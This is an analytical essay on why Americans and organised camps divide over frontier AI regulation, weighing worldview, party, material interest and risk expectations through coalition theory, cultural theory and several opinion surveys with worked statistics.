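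Bannon accuses the companies that ask for safety rules of building a cartel. That accusation alone doesn't establish a devil shift, because he may be right about their power rather than exaggerating it. A researcher would have to compare his beliefs about the companies with independent evidence of their influence and aims.

The evidence linking belief to coordination is stronger. In a dispute over marine protected areas off California, Weible asked participants which organisations they sought to coordinate with. The resulting clusters matched participants' policy core beliefs, which predicted coordination better than perceptions of power did. But the coalition against the protected areas consisted mainly of commercial and recreational fishers, who presumably stood to lose fishing grounds, so their beliefs matched their interests. The two kinds of fishers also disagreed about the causes of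 the problem and formed separate groups within the coalition.

Other studies that Sabatier and Weible review give more weight to self-interest and party politics. Research on offshore oil leasing found that self-interest mattered more for organisations that pursue economic gain than for those with an ideological purpose. Another study found that actors gave up some policy core beliefs to keep their party united and win votes. If AI policy works the same way, shared beliefs should explain the conduct of a safety non-profit better than that of the trade association Schruers heads.

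### Four routes to change

Sabatier and Weible describe four ways policy can change despite such stubborn beliefs. One is learning, which may take ten years or more and mostly affects secondary beliefs. For example, officials might learn that a training threshold misses dangerous models and replace it without reconsidering whether to regulate.

Outside shocks, such as a recession or a change of government, can work much faster. They move money, public attention and legal authority from one coalition to another, so policy can change even if nobody's beliefs do. The Democratic victory in November 2026 was such a shock for AI policy, and Trahan began to rework the FRONTIER Act that month.

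An internal shock is a failure within the policy area itself. The framework's examples include the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and the theft of a frontier model would be a close equivalent. An internal shock also redistributes resources, but it affects beliefs more directly because it makes the dominant coalition doubt its policies and confirms what its critics already thought.

The fourth route is a negotiated agreement, which requires what mediators call a "hurting stalemate", a situation every side finds unacceptable. Sabatier and Weible also recommend a neutral chair, a place for every significant group, including the difficult ones, and at least six meetings over about a year. The dispute must depend largely on facts that the parties can investigate together, so Sabatier and Weible consider abortion unsuitable. Frontier AI looks more suitable, since much of the argument is about what the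 systems will do, but the parties may not be able to settle that before they have to act. A company content with the absence of federal rules also has little reason to negotiate, unless it considers fifty sets of state rules worse than federal ones.

These routes weaken the objection that stable worldviews cannot explain the Trump administration's reported move toward reviewing models in May 2026. Under the framework, a shock can rapidly change policy core beliefs without changing the deep core. Officials could therefore have kept their faith in markets while changing their minds about AI, but in that case their worldview had not determined their position on it.

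A coalition's failure to pass a law is also poor evidence that it lacks unity. Heinmiller (2023), in *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change*, argues that defenders of the status quo effectively block major change as long as they control a veto player, someone whose consent the change needs. In Utah, Fiefia's bill had unanimous support in a House committee but died in the Senate.

### Cultural theory as the deep core

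The framework gives general values a place but leaves their content vague. In *Cultural Theory and the Measurement of Deep Core Beliefs*, Ripberger, Gupta and colleagues (2014) complain that researchers have defined and measured the deep core differently across studies. They want a standard measure with more than one dimension that works with several research methods and applies to virtually any policy, and conclude that cultural theory provides one. For AI, this would mean measuring people's attitudes to hierarchy and individualism, then checking whether those with similar scores join the same coalition.

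A companion article, *Belief System Continuity and Change in Policy Advocacy Coalitions* (Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues, 2014), considers whether cultural theory could specify the beliefs that bind a coalition, explain why those beliefs last, and account for how coalitions coordinate and control their members. If it can account for coordination and control, researchers could observe how coalitions are organised as well as what their members think. An egalitarian coalition should have trouble giving its members orders, while a hierarchical one should have a recognised leadership. *Toward a cognitive theory of shifting coalitions and policy change* (2016) also combines the two theories, using four types of cultural bias to explain why coalitions shift.

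The survey measures of worldviews are a weak point. In *Construct Validity of Cultural Theory Survey Measures*, Swedlow, Ripberger and colleagues (2020) found that existing items predict attitudes reasonably well but generally lack face and content validity, meaning that they don't look like good measures of the worldviews and don't cover them properly. Jenkins-Smith and Silva were among the co-authors, so the criticism comes from within the field. A worldview scale could therefore predict who joins an AI coalition even if it is unclear what the scale measures.

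### Coalitions on new issues

Most research on the framework concerns disputes that have lasted decades. In *Drivers for policy agreement in nascent subsystems*, Ingold, Fischer and Cairney studied a newer one, over the regulation of fracking in the United Kingdom and two Swiss cantons. They tested whether organisations agreed on policy because they shared core beliefs, because they followed scientists or powerful bodies, or because they knew each other from earlier work. Earlier contact mattered far more than the other two factors. However, the study measured agreement on policy design, and lasting alliances had not yet formed.

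*Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) reviews the few studies of new issues and reports that beliefs about them are more fluid and fragmented, and that some of the framework's main assumptions did not hold. Allies may form "coalitions of convenience", and people may borrow their policy core beliefs from older, related issues, as critics of present AI harms seem to do when they call for antitrust and consumer protection.

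American frontier AI policy is still young by the signs these researchers use. The issue is new, little policy is established, and nobody has settled whether states or the federal government should be in charge. The safety camp also fits the finding about former contacts, since its core grew out of a mailing list and a web forum long before Congress took an interest.

The effects of former contacts and worldviews are hard to separate, though, because people may have met through a shared outlook. Fischer and Löhr, in *Coalition Formation Between Core Beliefs and Secondary Aspects in Nascent Subsystems*, write that actors on new issues rely on deep core beliefs as well as prior knowledge. If people sort themselves by worldview slowly, today's mixed camps may become more uniform as the issue matures. As with the theory of surprise, this prediction is testable only if its defenders set a deadline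 in advance.

### From a worldview to a bill

A dislike of hierarchy doesn't imply any particular position on audits or training thresholds, so somebody has to connect them. According to the Narrative Policy Framework, people often do this with a story. *The Narrative Policy Framework*, by Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, identifies four elements of these stories. The setting includes the laws, evidence and economic conditions that the storyteller treats as relevant. The characters are usually victims, villains who harm them, and heroes who promise relief. The plot connects the characters over time, and the moral is often the policy the storyteller wants. Any text that has at least one character and refers to a public policy counts as a policy narrative.

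Egalitarians and individualists might tell different stories about the bill that would require a licence and an audit before release. An egalitarian might describe a market in which a few executives race for profit, workers and the public bear the danger, and independent auditors expose what the companies have hidden. An individualist might describe inventors who are close to developing new medicines but are stopped by officials and established firms with paperwork, while patients wait. In both stories, whether to pass the bill seems to follow from who is to blame, so a listener who already distrusts the people blamed can accept the conclusion without reading the bill.

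The framework assumes that people have limited time and information and use mental shortcuts. Shanahan and colleagues cite research in which a positive or negative feeling came 100 to 250 milliseconds before conscious thought. This makes it plausible that a familiar villain could influence someone's opinion of a bill, but doesn't show that the villain has to match the person's worldview.

Stories also depend on tactics. Groups that see themselves as losing try to draw in more people, typically by claiming that everyone bears the costs while a few enjoy the benefits. Groups that see themselves as winning try to keep the conflict small, and claim that a few bear the costs while everyone benefits. A campaign might therefore change its story after winning a vote even if its members' worldview stays the same. Researchers in this tradition also have their own measure of the devil shift, which compares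 how much a group casts its opponents as villains with how much it casts itself as the hero. It measures how a group portrays its opponents, which may differ from what its members privately think of them.

### Agreement without shared reasons

People who blame different causes for a problem can still support the same policy. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose using this deliberately in AI policy, where researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about advanced future systems often see themselves as rivals. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which the parties support a particular measure and set aside why it is right. Stix and Maas say such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. In a clumsy solution, by contrast, policymakers try to build each side's reasoning into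 the policy.

Stix and Maas's case for a united expert community is partly about influence. Policymakers may treat divided experts as just another set of interest groups, while a united community can present them with a coherent programme. Stix and Maas contrast the public quarrels over nanotechnology in the early 2000s with the work of scientists who agreed on opposing missile defences and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A few historical cases can't show how much unity contributed, but they make the proposal to unite reasonable.

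One of their examples is a set of norms for publishing AI research that others might misuse. Some supporters would be worried about criminals and disinformation, and others about the eventual open release of much more advanced systems. Both groups could accept the same precautions today.

Stix and Maas set two conditions. The underlying disagreement must look intractable, at least for now, and the parties must share an urgent practical problem. They admit that both are matters of judgment. Someone who thinks AI rules can wait has no reason to postpone the argument, and postponing it could mean missing a better policy that both sides might have reached through longer debate.

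The Advocacy Coalition Framework gives a reason to doubt that such alliances last. It predicts that allies will agree on the fundamentals and differ, if at all, over details. The parties to an incompletely theorized agreement instead agree on specific policies despite differing on the fundamentals. Stix and Maas warn that such an agreement may be brittle, since nobody has established where it ends. They also warn against settling on a vague principle such as "responsible AI development", which would hide the disagreement without producing a usable policy.

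Suppose critics of present harms and people who fear extinction both back independent audits of frontier models. When officials draft the audit standard, the first group will want tests for discrimination and the second will want tests for whether a model can escape control. If the auditors have the budget for only one set of tests, the allies will end up arguing about their different reasons for wanting audits, which they had set aside. Trahan and Obernolte similarly agreed on duties for developers but not on whether stricter state laws should remain in force.

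Blocking a measure is easier than passing one, because opponents only have to agree to reject it. The coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws never had to write a replacement, so its breadth is weak evidence about its members' worldviews. Those are more likely to show in amendments, audit standards and arguments over enforcement.

### What each explanation predicts

Seeing how allies respond when their circumstances change helps show whether beliefs or interests hold a coalition together, which a list of allies cannot settle. If a start-up begins to favour expensive safety rules after becoming a market leader, its interests probably matter more than its founders' view of society, which is unlikely to have changed with the company's market share.

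The effect of party is harder to isolate. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a report from the Breakthrough Institute, which studies energy and technology, argues that American elites increasingly divided over nuclear power by worldview from the 1960s onward, and that public opinion then followed them. If so, a survey could find that worldviews predict opinion even though many people had copied their leaders. A better test is a case where a leader takes a position that conflicts with the worldview common among the party's supporters.

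If people formed their expectations about AI independently of their worldviews, a serious incident that provided strong evidence of danger should move them in the same direction, whatever their politics.

| Explanation | Who allies with whom | A firm's market position changes | A party leader takes a side | A serious incident occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldview | People with similar attitudes to rank, markets and equality, even across parties | The firm's position stays the same while its leadership does | Supporters resist if the position offends their worldview | Each camp blames its usual villain, and few people change sides |
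| Material interest | Those who gain or lose from the same rule | The firm's position changes to suit its new interests | Little changes unless the leader can alter costs or contracts | Firms move if liability or lost customers make their old position expensive |
| Party | Members of the same party | Little changes | Supporters follow, and the other party's supporters may move away | Opinion divides once party leaders have interpreted the event |
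| Expectations about AI | People with similar forecasts, whatever their politics | Little changes unless the shift reveals something about the technology | Little changes unless the leader offers new evidence | People in every camp revise their forecasts in the same direction |

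## Surveys that measure worldviews

If worldviews divide people over AI regulation, then people's views on rank, equality and markets should help predict what they want done about AI, even after accounting for age, income and politics. Testing this requires a survey that measures both worldviews and opinions on AI policy in the same people. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct such survey, of 3,524 American adults in the spring of 2021. General attitudes did help predict whether people wanted AI regulated. However, only two of the four attitudes in the survey came from cultural theory, and egalitarians liked AI more than the theory would suggest.

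### From statements to scores

Researchers infer a person's worldview from how strongly they agree with a list of statements, but they have not settled on one list. *Navigating the Cultural Maze* (Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ones, including Dake's, Kahan's, and one that Hank Jenkins-Smith and his colleagues built in 1994, partly from Dake and Wildavsky's work. This last list has twelve statements, three for each of the four worldviews, and people rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Kahan's two scales can't identify fatalists, but this list gives fatalism its own score, so a survey using it could check whether fatalists really are indifferent to AI licensing.

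The choice of list affects the results. Borozdina and colleagues cite Johnson and Swedlow's finding that different ways of classifying people produced significantly different levels of support for the worldviews, even when most people fell into the same category.

A more basic requirement is that the answers within a scale go together. If people who agree with one hierarchical statement often reject the other two, the sum of their answers measures nothing in particular. The usual index of consistency is Cronbach's alpha. When the items vary about equally, it works out as

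α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of them. Three items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.56, while twelve such items would have an alpha of 0.84. Many researchers want at least 0.7, and three items reach that only if their average correlation is about 0.44. Anyone writing a short scale is therefore tempted to use statements that resemble one another, and such statements cover less of the worldview. That makes it harder to answer the complaint of Swedlow and colleagues about poor coverage.

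O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran into the consistency problem when they piloted a shortened version of Kahan's scales on groups of 50 and 150 people. That version mixed statements for and against each worldview, and its reliability was poor. Other researchers had also had trouble with the negative statements, so the team kept only positive ones, four for individualism and four for egalitarianism, and the new scales were reliable enough.

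This fix created two problems. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and this tendency cancels out on a scale with both positive and negative wording but is mistaken for conviction on a scale with only positive statements. Rejecting egalitarian statements is also weaker evidence of a belief in hierarchy than endorsing hierarchical ones would be.

### The 2021 survey

The online platform Lucid Theorem recruited the adults to match the American population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. A second group was made up of 425 students who had just finished a graduate AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's programmes. The study calls them experts, but only about 12 percent worked directly in AI. Most of the others had jobs in computing or engineering.

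Besides individualism and egalitarianism, the survey measured two attitudes that are not part of cultural theory. General risk aversion is a dislike of taking chances in everyday life, even when a small risk would bring a larger benefit. Techno-skepticism is unease about new technology and the motives of the people who develop it. The survey measured techno-skepticism with four statements, including "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable".

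People answered these questions before any mention of AI, so that their opinion of AI would not affect their answers. They then read a short definition of AI, with examples such as diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam and helping to run factories. They said whether they and society would benefit from AI, and whether they supported its use. They also answered separate questions on whether AI should be "carefully managed" and whether it should be "regulated by the government", since a person can want AI to be managed carefully without wanting the government to do it.

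Respondents then answered the same questions about six particular uses of AI: predicting crime, automating work, diagnosing disease, driving cars, personalising news and products, and weapons. Each use came with one sentence about its promise and one about the worries it raised. Members of the public saw three of the six uses, and the students saw all of them.

The researchers analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model. Because attitudes cannot be observed directly, this kind of model estimates each one from several answers, and at the same time estimates how strongly it is related to other things. In this model, social characteristics and the four attitudes influence how much benefit people expect from AI, and all of these influence what they support.

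To test whether the four attitudes mattered, the researchers refitted the model with every direct path from the attitudes to the five outcomes set to zero. This version fitted the data clearly worse, scoring 0.822 on a standard index where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.903 for the full model. The table below gives the percentage of variance in people's opinions that each version explained.

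| Opinion about AI | With the four attitudes | Without them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will benefit | 27.4 | 13.4 | 14.0 |
| Society will benefit | 26.2 | 11.0 | 15.2 |
| Support for use | 47.0 | 46.1 | 0.9 |
| Support for careful management | 23.5 | 9.0 | 14.5 |
| Support for government regulation | 20.1 | 8.4 | 11.7 |

Adding the attitudes to the model hardly changed how well it explained support for using AI, because both versions already included how much benefit each person expected, and people who expect AI to be useful generally want it used. The attitudes are still relevant because they help explain who expects a benefit. According to the study, the figures for use should be read with caution because the model fitted that variable less well than the others. Individualism, egalitarianism and risk aversion were all associated with more support for use, and techno-skepticism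 with less.

The public and the students both strongly favoured careful management. The phrase "carefully managed" leaves open who would do the managing, so an individualist who trusts companies to regulate themselves can endorse it as easily as someone who wants a federal regulator. The four attitudes explained a good deal of the remaining disagreement.

Support for government regulation is the outcome closest to the dispute over frontier AI, and adding the attitudes to the model more than doubled the variance it explained in that support. Both versions of the model included where people placed themselves between liberal and conservative, so the gain doesn't just reflect political ideology. Removing the paths from expected benefit to support, while keeping the attitudes, lowered the explained variance only from 20.1 to 19.0 percent. This is evidence against the idea that people judge regulation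 mainly by what AI will do for them, although a question about personal benefit is a crude measure of material interest. For example, it wouldn't show that someone who expects cheaper medicine also fears losing a job.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that support for governing AI reflects broader preferences about regulation, such as political orientation and individualism. People may simply be applying their existing views on regulation to AI. That fits the worldview explanation, but it also raises again the objection that the individualism scale is circular.

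The results also show that enthusiasm for AI and support for regulating it can go together. Older and more conservative people were less keen on both AI and government regulation of it. City dwellers, people with higher incomes and people in analytical jobs supported using AI more than others did, and also wanted more management and regulation. The students supported AI use by 1.17 points more than the public on a five-point scale, but the two groups differed by only 0.02 points on government regulation. These results are consistent with Justen's description of safety advocates who enjoy riding in driverless taxis.

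### Which of the four attitudes is a worldview?

The 11.7-point gain comes from all four attitudes combined. We can't tell from the comparison how much individualism and egalitarianism would have added on their own, and it is unclear whether the other two attitudes count as worldviews.

Techno-skepticism is harder to classify. One of the four statements used to measure it says that technology has become unmanageable, which is closer to a forecast than to a view of how society should be ordered. If techno-skeptics want AI regulated because they expect it to cause harm, that supports the explanation based on expectations. But another statement says that new technologies are more about profit than about improving people's lives, and an egalitarian would readily agree with that. The scale therefore mixes beliefs about danger with beliefs about motives. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues accept that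 individualism and egalitarianism may produce techno-skepticism, in which case worldviews would account for some of its influence.

Other surveys also link opinions about AI to general attitudes to science and technology. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a large survey of American adults, found that concern about AI was related to trust in science, experience with chatbots such as ChatGPT, and whether people favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. Cultural theorists associate precaution with egalitarians, but a person with no interest in equality could also favour it because they think new technologies often go wrong.

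In this survey, people who dislike taking risks in their own lives supported AI more, although cautious people usually resist new technology. They may have had AI's safety benefits in mind, since the survey's descriptions mentioned earlier diagnosis and fewer road accidents. General risk aversion seems to be a poor guide to who will want AI restrained.

### Egalitarians who like AI

In the survey, people with more egalitarian views tended to expect more personal benefit from AI and generally supported its use more. Researchers have found the reverse for many other technologies, and cultural theory implies that egalitarians should distrust a technology that a few rich companies control. More egalitarian members of the public also tended to be more supportive of AI weapons, although more egalitarian students tended to be less supportive of them.

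O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may expect automated systems to weaken the hierarchies egalitarians dislike. Someone who has faced prejudice from an employer, for example, might prefer that a machine read job applications. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) similarly describe AI appealing to people as a substitute for human institutions they distrust. Neither survey asked people whether they thought this way. If they did, their approval might not last, because critics of AI's present harms say that such software often repeats the prejudice. An egalitarian who came to believe this could turn against the system without changing their values.

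Individualism, egalitarianism and risk aversion are quite different attitudes, yet all three predicted more support for AI. The wording of the questions, rather than people's worldviews, could explain this. People could score highly on each attitude just by agreeing with the survey's statements, so a habit of agreeing would raise all three scores and perhaps support for AI as well.

Some respondents seem to have answered carelessly. Individualism and egalitarianism should be somewhat opposed, and they clearly were among the students. They were much less opposed among the public until the researchers removed the people who did worst on the survey's attention checks. But removing those people made little difference to most of the results. A habit of agreeing also can't explain why people who scored high on techno-skepticism supported AI less, since they had agreed with just as many statements.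 The finding about egalitarians is probably not purely an artefact, but it needs repeating with better scales.

Attitudes also depend on which use of AI people have in mind. Older and more conservative respondents were less favourable to AI in general, but more favourable than others to its use in predicting crime and in weapons. Support for government regulation was also higher for those two uses. A frontier model can write software, advise patients or help plan an attack, so two people with the same worldview may disagree about licensing it because one is thinking of medical advice and the other of an attack.

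### How much is a correlation of 0.3?

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, was a prominent critic of worldview scales, arguing that they explain too little of the variation in perceived risk to be of much use.

Suppose that scores on a worldview scale have a correlation of r = 0.3 with support for an AI licence. Squaring gives r² = 0.09, so worldview explains 9 percent of the variance in support. If both variables are normally distributed, the share of people above the median on the worldview scale who are also above the median on support is

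1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which for r = 0.3 is 59.7 percent. With no relationship at all, it would be 50 percent. Someone who knew only a person's worldview and had to guess which half of the population that person's opinion fell in would be right about six times in ten. That is a real advantage over tossing a coin, but four in ten people would be on the "wrong" side.

For the 2021 results, the square root of the explained variance gives the correlation for the same formula. For government regulation, adding the four attitudes to the model raises the correlation between predicted and actual support from 0.29 to 0.45, and the share of correct guesses from about 59 to about 65 percent. Guesses about the answers people actually gave would be right somewhat less often, because the model estimates the opinions behind the five-point answers and removes some of the random error in the attitude scales.

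Defenders of the theory can reply that poor questionnaires hide real relationships. Random error in either measure shrinks a correlation according to

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If the true correlation were 0.5, and the reliabilities were 0.56 for the worldview scale and 0.7 for the question about the licence, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.31. So a weak result may mean that worldviews matter little or that the scale is poor. But without a better scale, researchers could blame the scale for any weak result.

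Flanders and Nungsari offer a check on the size of the effect that doesn't depend on the scales of cultural theory. They used provisional World Values Survey data on whether 40,960 people in 24 national samples thought AI was good or bad for humanity. They sorted respondents into eleven profiles by general values and social position, deliberately leaving out anything about AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49.1 percent in the least favourable profile to 62.2 percent in the most favourable. This 13.1-point gap is between the two most extreme of eleven groups, yet it is smaller than the gap of about 19 points between the upper and lower halves in the r = 0.3 example.

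Most of the disagreement about AI was therefore between people with broadly similar values. Optimism about science and technology in general was the best single predictor of views on AI, and was among the leading predictors in every country. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its question was about AI's effect on humanity, so it is only indirect evidence about support for rules. Still, its results make it less likely that a few broad outlooks sort the public into firmly opposed camps over AI.

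Worldview can be weakly related to opinion among the public but more strongly related among campaigners. At a correlation of 0.3, about 74 percent of people whose worldview score is two standard deviations above average would support the licence more than the median person does. Coalitions may draw their most active members from such people. Flanders and Nungsari also cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that ordinary citizens' opinions are less ideologically consistent than those of political elites. Worldview could therefore have a modest influence on the public and a larger one on lobbyists, legislators and campaign staff, but surveys of the public cannot confirm this.

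Georgia Tech's students were at least closer to the technology than the public was, so their answers give a little evidence about professional interest. They were much more likely than the public to think that self-driving cars and automated work would benefit society, which fits the interests of people who hope to build such things. But they were slightly less likely to think so of recommendation systems, which also earn their industry money. They were also less individualistic and less skeptical of technology than the public, by about half a point on each standardised scale, so their values could explain much of their enthusiasm.

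### Before ChatGPT

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran their survey about eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their respondents were thinking of spam filters and self-driving cars, and probably not of systems that might escape human control. Someone can be unconcerned about how spam filters are regulated and still want a ban on superintelligence.

The early date is also an advantage, because party leaders had said little about AI in 2021 that voters could copy. Copying is therefore a less plausible explanation for these answers than for answers from 2026.

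The survey did not measure hierarchy or fatalism directly, so it can't show whether hierarchists would support a licence. It also examined individualism and egalitarianism separately, not in combination, so it would miss any distinctive view of AI among people like Kahan's cowboy.

The researchers assume that values shape opinions about AI rather than the reverse. They reason that values form over many years from many experiences, while opinions about AI were too new and weak in 2021 to reshape them. That is sensible, but they acknowledge that models with different causal directions can fit the same data equally well. Their argument also gets weaker as AI becomes more important in people's lives. Someone who loses a job to an AI system in 2026 might come to think differently about markets, and a survey would then find a link between individualism and views on AI policy, but the influence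 would run from AI to values.

A stronger test would ask people about the twelve Jenkins-Smith statements, their party, the capabilities they expect AI to have, and particular clauses of a bill, such as one requiring a licence before release. It would ask about expectations separately because they may matter more than ideology. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, people's regulatory preferences were much more strongly associated with a high perceived risk from AI than with being on the left or right. Interviewing the same people again after an incident would help show whether their expectations, values or policy preferences changed first.

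### Arkansas and Seoul

Even the Jenkins-Smith statements may not measure worldviews well everywhere. Borozdina and colleagues tested them in online surveys of 558 people in Arkansas in the winter of 2015–16 and 1,374 people in Seoul in the summer of 2019. They calculated Cronbach's alpha for each worldview, checked whether the twelve statements fell into the expected clusters, and tested whether the scores predicted people's political ideology, concern about the environment and belief that nature is fragile.

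Most of the scales were reasonably consistent, but the hierarchy scale was not in Seoul, where people who agreed with one statement about hierarchy did not reliably agree with the others. A weak relationship between hierarchy and support for AI licensing in Seoul would be hard to interpret, because the scale itself could have caused it. The worldview scores predicted all three opinions more strongly in Arkansas than in Seoul.

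Some of this may have nothing to do with Korean culture. The surveys were more than three years apart, one concentrated on energy and the other on the environment, and a largely rural American state differs from a capital city in many ways besides nationality. The check on the clusters was also limited. Because the theory has four worldviews, the researchers decided in advance to look for four clusters, so they could test whether the statements fitted that scheme but not whether a different number would have fitted the answers better.

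The trouble with measuring hierarchy affects research within the United States as well as comparisons with Korea. American egalitarians tend to be Democrats and individualists tend to be Republicans, so it is difficult to separate the influence of either worldview from that of party. Hierarchists, according to research that Borozdina and colleagues review, move between liberal and conservative positions depending on the policy. They would be the best group for telling worldview and party apart in a dispute over AI, but researchers lose much of that opportunity when a questionnaire measures hierarchy badly or leaves it out, as the 2021 survey did.

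### National scores and individual opinions

Some research on culture and AI compares countries instead of people. It often uses the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for countries on dimensions such as individualism and uncertainty avoidance, which is how uncomfortable people in a society are with the unknown. Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues compared these scores with a 2024 index of how prepared governments are for AI in *The association between national culture and AI readiness*.

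In *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024) examined how uncertainty avoidance in Europe relates to the risks people see in AI and to whether they would rather have the government or the industry regulate it. The choice between government and industry regulation is much like the one that divides Speaker Johnson from the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. But uncertainty avoidance concerns comfort with the unknown, not the rank and group membership that distinguish the worldviews of cultural theory. A nation that dislikes uncertainty might deal with it through strict officials, close-knit communities or large private insurers.

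A national score also cannot explain a disagreement within one country. Hofstede's scheme would give Bernie Sanders and David Sacks the same scores because they live in the same national culture.

A relationship between countries also need not hold between the people in them. Suppose that 80 percent of people in country A are individualists, and that 60 percent of the individualists and 80 percent of the rest want the government to regulate AI. In country B, 20 percent are individualists, and 30 percent of the individualists and 50 percent of the rest want regulation. Overall support is then 64 percent in A and 46 percent in B. A researcher who compared the national averages would conclude that individualism goes with support for regulation, although in both countries individualists support it less than other people do.

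Values may not relate to views of AI in the same way for individuals everywhere. Flanders and Nungsari found that a preference for secular reasoning went with a favourable view of AI among people they call secular moderate pluralists. The relationship seemed to be reversed among people who trusted institutions and belonged to civic groups, although the evidence for that was weaker. Their most religious and traditional group of countries had the highest average approval of AI but was not especially optimistic about science. An American finding about individualists and regulation might not hold in Germany or Korea, where people have different governments and companies in mind when they answer.

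## Surveys of party, perceived risk and country

The public may disagree about AI rules much less than the organised camps do, which would leave less disagreement for worldviews to explain. In December 2025, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked 14,239 adults in seven countries whether they agreed that "AI requires regulation". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average answer was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint. But people can agree that AI needs some regulation without supporting a licence, an audit or a particular regulator. Schruers, who wants one standard for all fifty states, could agree as readily as Sanders. The study therefore also included an experiment in which people had to choose.

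### Choosing between two proposals

Each respondent compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three pairs each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal had three features: its purpose (strengthening "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation), who would write the rules (government authorities or technology firms), and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. These features were set at random so that the researchers could estimate how much each one influenced people's choices.

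People chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also preferred government to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only 2.9 points each. These figures understate the preferences, because the two proposals in a pair often shared a feature. The design excluded identical pairs, so the two proposals differed in purpose in four pairs out of seven. In the other three, whichever proposal a person picked had the same purpose as the one they rejected. If e is the published effect, the share choosing safety when the purposes differed is

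1/2 + (e/2) ÷ (4/7) = 1/2 + 7e/8

which is 61 percent for all seven countries together. The table applies the same formula to each country and feature.

| Country | AI requires regulation (average, 1–7) | Chose safety over innovation (%) | Chose government over firms (%) | Chose international over national (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 69 | 55 | 53 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 68 | 55 | 54 |
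| United States | 5.40 | 65 | 52 | 50 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 62 | 47 | 56 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 58 | 48 | 54 |
| India | 4.77 | 53 | 51 | 55 |
| China | 5.59 | 51 | 59 | 46 |

The surveys show disagreement, but more on some issues than on others. About two-thirds of choices in Britain, Germany and the United States favoured safety. In India and China, the preference for safety fell just short of statistical significance. Americans split almost evenly on whether government or companies should write the rules, which is the question most relevant to cultural theory.

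An even split could mean that half the public firmly wants government in charge and half firmly wants companies, or that most people hardly care and choose more or less at random. The averages would be the same in both cases. Even the less popular options received ratings above the midpoint, which suggests that few people strongly objected to any of them. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the weak preferences. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but those who passed had only slightly stronger preferences.

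### Perceived risk, ideology and trust

People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw mostly opportunity, after allowing for country, age, education, income and several attitudes. In the experiment they also preferred safety to innovation much more strongly, as did people who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected AI to affect them badly. Support for regulation did not differ significantly between left and right. The researchers had predicted that people on the left would be keener on government rule-making, but the difference was modest.

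The lack of an ideological divide is more of a problem for the worldview explanation than for the party one, because the survey did not ask about party. It placed people on the left or right by asking whether incomes should be more equal, whether business should be in public or private hands, and whether governments or individuals should provide for people's needs. These questions about equality and markets are much like some of Kahan's. However, the researchers averaged the three answers into one score, which would put an egalitarian who distrusts the state near the middle. They also pooled seven countries, so a relationship that exists only in the United States could have disappeared in the combined results.

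Perceived risk predicts support for regulation weakly, though better than ideology does. Its simple correlation with support was 0.11, compared with 0.02 for ideology. The correlation for internationalism was higher, at 0.23. The survey measured internationalism by asking whether one's country should work with others on global problems even if that means giving up some sovereignty. This is a general attitude that doesn't concern AI specifically, so it resembles a worldview more than perceived risk does, although it isn't one of the four worldviews in cultural theory. Some of the correlation may come from respondents' habit of agreeing, since the questions on internationalism and regulation appeared one after the other and used the same agree–disagree scale.

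Perceived risk also reflects more than a forecast of harm, because the question asked whether AI "presents an opportunity or a risk to human society", which lets people give an overall verdict on the technology. People who distrusted technology companies were more likely to call AI a risk (a correlation of −0.37 between trust and perceived risk). Their distrust may lead them to expect harm, as the worldview explanation implies, or the reverse may be true.

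People's estimates of the risk also had little bearing on whom they wanted to write the rules, and trust mattered more. Those with confidence in their government favoured government rules more strongly, while those with confidence in technology companies favoured them only slightly. Trust in government and trust in technology companies went together in this survey, with a correlation of 0.44, although cultural theory might lead us to expect people who trust markets to distrust officials.

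### Elites and organised camps

The researchers also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who were highly educated and had a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The effect of a safety purpose was 8.5 points smaller among the elite group, and the effect of government rule-making was 8.6 points larger. The greater appeal of innovation to the elite group fits material interest, since well-paid professionals may expect to gain from AI, but material interest doesn't obviously explain their preference for government over companies.

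Differences between countries may explain some of this gap. About 48 percent of the Indian respondents and 35 percent of the Chinese had high incomes by the survey's national brackets, compared with roughly 13 percent of the British, Germans and Americans. The elite group therefore probably contains many people from the two countries where safety had the least appeal, and China also had the strongest preference for government. The researchers did not plan the comparison in advance and describe it as exploratory. People with high incomes are also not necessarily lobbyists or legislators, so the result is weak evidence about the camps in Washington.

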